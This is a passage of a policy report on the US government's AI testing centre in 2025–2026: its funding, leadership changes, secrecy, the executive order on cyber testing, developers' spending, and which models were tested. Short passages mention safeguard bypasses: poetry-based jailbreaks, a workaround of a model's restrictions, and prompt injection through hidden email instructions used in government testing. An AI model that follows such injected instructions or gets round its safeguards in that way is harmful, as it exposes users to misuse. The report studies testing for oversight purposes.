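Much of the $84 million would pay for work other than testing new models. IFP's limited centre would run the core tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for weapons and cyber risks, for less than a third of the price. The larger centre would test more widely and more often, but would also do more work with the intelligence agencies, standards bodies and industry. Someone who cares only about tests before release could reasonably ask for much closer to $26 million, with more of it for computing.

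Other agencies also have expertise that the centre doesn't need to duplicate. IFP expects the energy and homeland security departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It assigns few staff to testing general ability because the industry already does this well. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on budgets of $10 million to $15 million a year, although the number doesn't show how thorough they were.

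The pace of hiring is another reason for caution. To go from 22 posts to 184, the centre would have to hire about 160 people without a permanent director. NIST expects its 34 new posts to provide only 25 full-time-equivalent staff in the first year. If funding grew faster than the centre could hire, the extra money would go to contractors or remain unspent.

A small centre would work best with a short list of tasks, and the White House could shorten the list without asking Congress. So far the White House has kept duties far removed from testing. According to NIST, the renamed centre still has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

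## The US testing centre since 2025: leaders, publication and control

Since January 2025 the US centre has changed its name twice, lost three directors and stopped publishing its findings, while its funding from Congress stayed at $10 million a year. Some of these changes limited what its staff could do, while others did not affect the testing but gave outsiders less reason to trust it. The only detailed accounts of several of the most important changes come from anonymous officials.

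### 2025: a cancelled order and a new name

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute, kept its access to models, which rested on agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed five months earlier. The Congressional Research Service notes that under these agreements NIST would receive major new models before and after release. The repeal did, however, remove the institute's political protection.

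In February, Fortune (2025) reported on threatened layoffs at the institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the director of NIST had already left. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a campaign group called the Center for AI Policy, told the magazine that the cuts, if confirmed, would save very little and would take away the country's means of spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered Fortune's questions. The number of testers the institute lost that year is not public. In a team of a few dozen at most, three or four resignations could remove a whole speciality.

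In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* reports that the centre's mission was to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI and to ensure American dominance of AI standards. A tester that also has to promote an industry has a reason to go easy on it. But the tests that mattered most for security continued. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* describes the centre working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test how well their models could hack and how much they could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon.

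### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. Before Burns had completed the formalities of starting, the department gave the job to Chris Fall instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official confirmed the change and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

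The White House probably removed Burns because of his ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that it did so after realising that he had worked for the company, which was then fighting the administration in court over military uses of its models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to those ties and reports that he held the job for four days. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer since December 2024, so if the Post is right, the White House apparently hadn't checked it before he took the job.

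Burns had inside knowledge of how two of the leading developers work, and the centre has few ways to hire people with such knowledge at federal pay. Fall, by contrast, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The change probably harmed recruitment more than it harmed that spring's tests. The centre needs people who have worked at developers, and anyone from Anthropic now had reason to fear losing a government job within a week of getting it.

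Testing expanded under Fall. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The agreements let government staff test models in classified settings (AI Law Wiki, 2026), which helps with tests that depend on secret information about weapons. The announcement disappeared from the government's website that month. Its link later led to the centre's general page, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

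Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. The Commerce Department confirmed the departure without giving a reason, but an unnamed official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department had announced Fall in April as "the next Director", without suggesting a short stay. But the same official said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, so the department may have known that Fall was leaving.

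Raman became acting director of the centre three weeks after being sworn in at NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". On 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent director.

Engineers can run tests under an acting head, so a permanent director matters more for hiring, bargaining with developers and defending the centre's role against other agencies. Fall's departure left the centre without its own leader at a bad time, 12 days before other parts of the government were due to finish new rules for testing frontier models.

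### The halt to published findings

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security. The pause would last while the government put Trump's new executive order on AI into effect. The sources linked the pause to growing fear that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and share the results within the government.

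No official has publicly confirmed those reasons. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that Trump's AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies, which neither confirms nor defends the instruction. The halt itself is better documented. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing and that Congress had started asking why in August. The explanation has also become less convincing, because the main deadline in the executive order passed on 1 August and the centre was still not publishing three months later.

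Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government networks. But he argued that open findings help other researchers build on the work, and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

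Budd's best evidence concerned Chinese models. The centre had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026, and had reported serious security weaknesses in its open-weight models. American businesses could use those reports to decide whether to install them. Keeping such findings secret protects very little, because anyone can download the models and test them, including the attackers officials worry about. The argument for secrecy is stronger for an unreleased American model, where a detailed report could show criminals which system to use and what it does best. A rule that treated the two cases differently would have answered most of Budd's complaint.

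### What a tester loses when nobody can check its results

The halt in publication may not have reduced what the government knows, since secret results can be as accurate as published ones. The staff run the same tests, and officials with security clearance read the reports. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers' agreements with the centre never promised public reports.

Outside experts can find mistakes only in work they can read. Readers of the UK institute's report on Mythos Preview, for example, could see from the number of attempts and the cap on tokens that the success rate was uncertain and probably too low. If a secret report describes a weak test set-up, only the few people who wrote it, or officials who may not know what to look for, can catch the problem.

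Secrecy also makes disputes harder to settle, as with the Commerce Department's June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the department apparently acted on a tip from another company, which had noticed a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. If that is right, the government's most forceful action against a model that year did not start with its own testing. Either way, the government had published no test that outsiders could use to judge whether the danger justified the order, so if a company calls such a decision political, the government has no published results to answer with.

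Publication probably also helps the centre recruit staff and raise money. Researchers who accept federal pay often want their names on work that others can read and cite, and members of Congress find it easier to vote more money for a body when they can see what it produces.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that Trump signed on 2 June moved the centre of government testing towards the intelligence agencies. It covers one kind of danger, a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, and leaves out biology, chemistry and loss of control. The text in the Federal Register sets up a process with several steps:

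1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and vital services, build a secret set of tests, called a classified benchmark, and a threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it passes that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
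3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations in April 2026. Under the order, the government's 30 days would have ended when those organisations got access.

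Thirty days would be a long time compared with earlier testing. The UK institute could run its light and standard tiers of testing one after the other in that time, but not trials with volunteers. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected that draft out of concern for innovation, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was shorter.

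A model has to reach a threshold score on the benchmark before the government counts it as covered. If testers give a dangerous model too few tokens or poor tools at that stage, it could score below the threshold, and the government would have no claim to the 30 days. Outsiders couldn't spot the error because both the benchmark and the threshold are secret.

The order also gives the NSA's director unusual control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and proposes independent assessors. Budd read the order as also letting the director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The wording allows this reading, although it more naturally refers to the threshold.

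It is unclear what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers have finished, or while they still disagree with the developer about how to fix a problem. The Brennan Center concludes that the developer could release the model anyway, since the scheme is voluntary, but would have to weigh the threat of legal and financial retaliation. The June order against Anthropic made that threat real before the new process had started.

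### What is public of the August framework

The order required a framework, a set of rules for steps two to four, by 1 August. A White House official said the government had met the deadline but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires the framework to cover confidentiality, computer security, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders, but how it deals with any of these is not public.

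On 4 August officials went over the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework, yet the White House withheld the framework too. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

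The official had a point about the tests, which developers could game if they saw them. But the government could publish the rules about access, including how long testers get a model, who may see it and how they must protect it, without revealing any test questions. This would also help smaller developers, which otherwise have to guess whether the scheme applies to them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the government had left most open-source developers out of the preview. By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for publication.

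Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and got 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything. The pages still showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

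America's allies are uncertain too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and that the British government did not answer Axios' questions about it. A month later, the UK institute lost access to new models for 17 days at the White House's request.

The government kept reviewing models while officials were still writing the rules. Forlini reports that it worked with Anthropic to strengthen security on the two models it had taken off the market, worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and received Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release later that month. The companies' cooperation therefore didn't depend on the framework. Forlini doesn't say which staff did the reviews.

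### Who would run the classified tests

The order names agencies but creates no team and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much each agency would have to spend or which would do the technical work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, found reasons to doubt each of the three lead agencies. The table lists its findings beside the jobs in the order.

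| Body | Job under the order | Staff and expertise |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the benchmark; its director decides which models are covered | Escaped the worst cuts, but lost leaders in a political purge in 2025 |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmark; its director advises the NSA's | Lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark; sets up a clearing house for software flaws | Knows the threats to banks, but lacks wider expertise in AI risks |
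| NIST, the centre's parent | Advises through its director | Has the centre's testers, on $10 million a year |

The centre has the least authority in the table, although testing frontier models is already its job. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The NSA has an AI Security Center, and the president directed the agency in a separate memorandum of 5 June to work with industry on protecting advanced AI. The NSA's specialists know far more about real attacks than a civilian agency could, but getting a language model to hack takes a different skill, which comes from working with many models, as the centre has.

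The government has used the centre more than the order suggests. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had made it one of its main ways of judging which models were a real advance in dangerous abilities. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still described it as having a role in the framework. The sensible arrangement would combine the NSA's knowledge of attacks with the centre's experience of models, which is close to what Budd asked for. It is secret whether the NSA and the centre now work that way.

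### The move towards the White House

Several officials were competing for control of AI policy by the summer of 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial system had caught the attention of the White House chief of staff. The Journal called the June order a win for both Cairncross and Bessent.

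In October, Trump also named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would head it and coordinate the government's dealings with AI. The force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The centre took its current name, CAISSI, around the same time. Congress provided no extra money with the new name, and nothing public suggests that the renaming changed the tests.

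On 12 October The Information reported that three unnamed senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, which summarised the story, could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. On 8 November ABC News, citing two former officials, reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer ABC's specific questions about the centre.

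These accounts are all anonymous, but they come from people with different interests and all describe a shift of control, so some shift probably took place. Its form is less certain, because The Information described a move of three people and ABC News described an informal arrangement. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

The unnamed officials also disagree on why it happened. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns arrived and left, and two months before Cairncross reportedly stopped the centre from publishing.

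Critics told ABC News that the White House could now change or bury findings to please the technology industry. The risk is real, but the centre never had a court's independence, because it has always belonged to a department whose head the president chooses and can dismiss. The move put the testers closer to people with a political stake in the results. After what happened to Burns, staff also had reason to think their past employers mattered to those people.

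Supporters of the move argue that the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Officials who report directly to the president's advisers can warn the White House about a model sooner, and a warning does no good if it arrives after the release. White House staff may also get secret information about weapons and attacks more easily. The argument about money is weaker so far, because the White House had asked for a bigger budget before the move.

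The change could make the tests better or worse. Three senior people who spend their days advising the White House have less time to supervise the engineers in a small team, but the tests could improve if the three bring back classified knowledge and clearer priorities. The public cannot tell which has happened while the centre publishes nothing.

Britain also moved its testers closer to the head of government in 2026, when the UK institute joined the prime minister's department. The institute has continued to publish results, so testers can work near the top of government and still publish. In Washington, the official who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing is now reportedly one of the two men in charge of its senior staff.

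## Government testing budgets and developers' spending on safety

The UK institute and the US centre together had about $100 million for their most recent full year. The companies whose models they test spend far more, but mostly on building and selling AI. It is hard to establish how much the companies spend on making AI safer, partly because people disagree about which work counts.

### What the developers spend

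Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Its computing bill was about three times that of 2024.

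Spending on computing then grew faster. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that computing went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Even if research took only half, Anthropic spent more on research computing every four days than the UK institute gets in a year.

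Anthropic's computing bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Even the amount of computing is uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind in late 2025 ranged from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips.

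| Organisation | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66 million (about $89 million) | All its work, including research that isn't testing |
| US centre | October 2025 to September 2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with its loan | All its duties |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $12.65 billion | All operating expenses |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $7.33 billion | Computing and infrastructure, for research and customers |
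| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | The same, for three months |
| OpenAI | 2026 | About $50 billion, committed | Computing for all purposes |

Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about 142 times the UK institute's budget and more than 800 times the US centre's, even with the loan. These ratios are a fair guide to which side will hire an engineer both want, but they don't measure how much either side spends on safety, because Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers and the institute's includes work unrelated to testing new models.

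In 2025, Anthropic's computing bill was about 82 times the UK institute's whole budget. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing. With the money announced in October, the institute might average at most £100 million a year, or about $135 million. Even at that upper figure, the ratio would be almost 300, more than three times as high as in 2025.

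Some of the growth in Anthropic's computing bill came from higher prices and has little to do with building more dangerous models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it bought $5.0 billion of computing that quarter under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

The gap is unlikely to close soon. By November Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In September, the total was $518 billion, and Anthropic had to pay about 80% of it whether or not it used the machines, according to a draft filing that Reuters saw that month.

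### Where safety spending begins and ends

The table doesn't show how much developers spend on safety, and an outsider can't work it out from the figures given. Epoch AI broke down three AI companies' spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, but it could not separate out staff spending for Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at $9.7 billion, based on projections The Information reported that December. The draft filing put the total almost $3 billion higher. The projections left out depreciation, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the gap is more than 30 times the UK institute's budget, so the estimate could be off by more than the cost of a large safety programme.

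Better accounts would help, but it would still be unclear what to count as safety spending, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. Training a model to reliably follow instructions prevents some harm and also gives customers a better product. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from both criminals and competitors. Filters that block dangerous requests run whenever customers use the model, so developers may count the computing cost as part of serving customers rather than as safety spending.

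Other costs of safety never appear as spending. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month to fix a problem mainly loses sales. A broad definition of safety spending would include donations that reach outside groups studying AI risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's expenses for that quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations, some of which may reach such groups. That quarter's charge was more than 20 times the UK institute's yearly budget.

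The broadest definition of safety spending would include nearly everything Anthropic spends, since the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The narrowest would count only the people and computing used to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The two totals could differ by billions of dollars, and the company could honestly report either one.

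A company would probably choose between them according to its audience, since investors want to hear that safety costs little and governments want to hear that the company spends generously on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who read Anthropic's October filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he is right, a safety total in the filing might well have been on the low side.

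Anthropic would have matched the UK institute and the US centre combined by spending 0.8% of its 2025 expenses on safety. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, less than 0.2% would be enough. Even without a total for its safety spending, Anthropic almost certainly spends more on AI safety than the two governments combined, on any reasonable definition.

Calculating a worldwide total would require deciding what counts as safety spending at every company included. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that global investment in AI safety "has paled" beside the sums for building and selling the technology, but gave no number. The comparison is surely right, though a precise ratio would mostly reflect how its author defined safety spending.

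Narrower figures would be more useful to a government than a developer's total spending on safety. A developer could publish how much computing it used to test a particular model for dangerous abilities, how many staff worked on those tests and how many weeks they had. Government testers could then compare their own effort on the same model with the developer's.

### What a tester has to match

A tester doesn't need a developer's budget because it only checks selected claims about a finished or nearly finished model, at a cost that depends on the claim. Similarly, an auditor checks a company's accounts for a small fraction of what the company spends.

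A tester can cheaply disprove some claims, such as a developer's claim that its safeguards stop people from getting weapons instructions, because one method that reliably gets round them is enough. The UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Outsiders with far less money also find gaps. The New York Times reported that academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-related instructions by using poetry.

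Checking a developer's claim that a model cannot carry out a certain attack is expensive. A failed attempt by the testers proves little unless they tried as hard as a determined attacker would. They need staff as good at elicitation as the developer's, and as many tokens for each attempt as the developer uses.

A government institute can afford to match a developer on one test. The UK institute's ten attempts with Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could use up to a billion tokens in total, which would cost up to $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. A hundred tests of that size would cost up to $1 million, about as much as IFP's ratios imply the US centre could spend on computing in a year with a $15 million budget. The centre could therefore match a developer on the tests it considers most important, but could not afford to do so on all of them.

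Token prices are falling, which helps testers. According to Nolan, price cuts that came with new models, together with contract discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. But cheaper tokens save money only if testers don't need more of them, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's cap.

Skill is harder for governments to match than computing, because it depends on pay and on familiarity with the model. The developer's staff have worked with the model for months before government testers first see it. Testers can learn some of what the staff know by talking to them, as the UK institute asked to do in 2024, but then they depend on the company for help as well as for the model.

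### Free use and the question of independence

Developers already give testers valuable help by letting them use models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised much more to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, under terms that the Cabinet Office announced and EconoTimes reported in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access to relevant models. Anthropic's contribution, worth up to £100 million, includes credits, trusted access and technical support. Neither company is giving cash. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research will also work with the lab.

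The lab is separate from the UK institute, so the gift does not directly pay for tests of new models, but it makes the developers the largest contributors to a public body that works on one of the main risks their models pose. The same initiative includes £65 million of public money for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures.

The contributions are small for the companies. OpenAI's £100 million is worth about one day of its planned computing spending for 2026. Anthropic's contribution may cost it much less than its stated value. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.945 billion computing bill, or less than 19% of its $16.286 billion revenue. If the lab uses the models as ordinary customers do, £100 million of credits at full price would therefore cost Anthropic less than £19 million in computing. The cost would be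 higher if Anthropic is short of machines and has to turn away paying customers. This is quite possible, since the company expects the supply of computing to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI.

A government testing body that depends on a company's gifts may hesitate to criticise that company. The company can let the gifts lapse, and officials who have built their work around its models would have to start again. The gifts could also influence the body's choices without the company intending it. Staff with free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models will learn those best and may look less closely at models they have to pay for. Company engineers who provide technical support also learn what the body is working on.

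Anthropic has warned investors of a similar problem in its own business. It said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, customers and competitors all at once, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also said that other companies might curtail, reprice or end its access to computing. A government lab that relies on Anthropic's credits faces the same risk from Anthropic.

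The UK institute has depended on developers' cooperation since it began, but it has still found flaws in their best models and published results about them. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. This record is good evidence that cooperation doesn't silence a tester, but it is incomplete because the public can't see whether the institute softened or dropped a finding.

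A tester that paid full price would still depend on the company, because it would need the company's consent to use an unreleased model. Accepting credits adds a smaller dependence but allows longer tests. Companies in other fields also help fund the agencies that regulate them. American drug companies, for example, pay fees towards the review of their products, but the law requires those fees, and a company can't withhold them because it dislikes a decision.

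The reply is convincing for free use during a short test, when the alternative is often a shallower test. It is weaker for a permanent laboratory that gets up to twice as much from two developers as from the government. EconoTimes does not report how long the credits last or whether they carry conditions. The risk would be much lower if the companies committed for a fixed number of years, had no say over publication and could not see what the lab asked their models. Replacing the gifts with public money would cost up to £200 million, £80 million more than the UK institute received in the same October package.

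## Models released in 2026 and models tested by governments

Nine leading developers released at least 51 models between 1 January and 5 December 2026, or about one a week. The UK institute and the US centre have published results for at least 13 of them, always after the developer had released the model to its first customers.

### The count

The nine developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. A release counts from the day the first outside customers got the model, however few they were. Models that a developer launched on the same day count as one release. For example, Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and goes only to trusted partners. The count leaves out cut-down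 versions of models already on the list, image models and models small enough to run on a personal computer.

| Developer | Releases in 2026 | Number | With a public government result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Mythos Preview (7 Apr), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Sonnet 5.5 (28 Sep), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Nov) | 12 | 5 |
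| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol (22 Sep), GPT-6.1 (29 Sep), GPT-6.2 (17 Nov) | 8 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), 4 Argon (30 Sep), 4 Carbon (28 Oct), 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov), 4 Neon (18 Nov) | 9 | 0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (8 Apr), Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), Muse Wonder (12 Oct) | 3 | 0 |
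| xAI | Grok 4.5 (8 Jul), Grok 4.7 (21 Sep) | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max-Thinking (26 Jan), Qwen3.5 (15 Feb), Qwen3.6-Plus (1 Apr), Qwen3.7-Max (20 May), Qwen3.8 (19 Jul) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | V4 (24 Apr), V4.1-Flash (10 Sep) | 2 | 1 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), K2.6 (20 Apr), K2.7 Code (16 Jun), K3 (16 Jul), K3.1 Pro (23 Oct) | 5 | 1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (12 Feb), GLM-5.1 (7 Apr), GLM-5.2 (16 Jun), GLM-5.3 (14 Aug), GLM-5.4 (23 Nov) | 5 | 1 |

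A model has a public result if either body has published a score or finding for it by name. Five of these models appear only as comparisons in reports about other models.

| Model | Tester | First published | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | UK, US | 6 days after release | Cyber; US also software, science and maths |
| GPT-5.5 | UK, US | Within two weeks | Cyber; US also software, science, maths and safeguards |
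| DeepSeek V4 | US, UK | 7 days | Cyber; US also software, science, maths and abstract reasoning |
| Mythos 5 | UK | About two months | Behaviour during a cyber test |
| GLM-5.2 | US, UK | About a month | Cyber; US also software, science, maths, safeguards and security |
| Kimi K3 | UK and US jointly | 7 days | Cyber |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK | 25 days | Behaviour in simulated attacks; later cyber |
| GPT-6.2 | UK | 14 days | Cyber |
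| Opus 4.6 | UK, US | Comparison only | Cyber; US also software, science, maths and safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | UK | Comparison only | Cyber |
| Opus 4.7 | US | Comparison only | Safeguards and security |
| Opus 4.8 | US | Comparison only | Cyber, software, science, maths and safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | UK | Comparison only | Cyber |

The publication date shows only when the public learned of a result. Testers may have had the model weeks earlier.

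Most of the public results concern hacking. Outsiders know least about one of the gravest risks, which is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. None of the results in the table measures how much a model would help. The closest is a US measurement of how often models answer sensitive questions about biology. In October the UK institute, AISI, did publish a study of whether leading coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information.

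### How much work "tested" can mean

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was fairly small, using one public benchmark and one cyber range. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

The benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which the model is given a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Its safeguards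 did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished all the steps in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%.

Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests. The model's overall cyber score therefore comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. But Kimi K3 trailed the best models by enough that the main conclusion still held. The testers reached that conclusion within a week, early enough for defenders to use it to prepare for the open release.

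The US centre calculates such overall scores with a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre converts ability into points, and every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its test of DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026), as the centre was then called, gave V4 about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The method can also fill in missing results when there is no time to run every test.

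The DeepSeek test covered nine benchmarks across five fields, and the centre published it a week after DeepSeek released a preview of the model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff also tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails and documents, and tried 30 public methods for getting round its refusals. They published the results a month after the model came out. Small details of the set-up changed the scores. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Its ExploitBench score was 21% in this assessment but 24% in the Kimi K3 report six days later.

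None of these tests included trials with human volunteers, yet each of them adds one to a count of tested models.

### Totals from the testers

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), published in December 2025, gave the UK institute's total as more than 30 models. Accounts published in July 2026 only repeated that figure, so there is no newer public total. The UK total is not comparable with the US centre's count of more than 40 evaluations, because NIST includes assessments after release and can evaluate one model several times.

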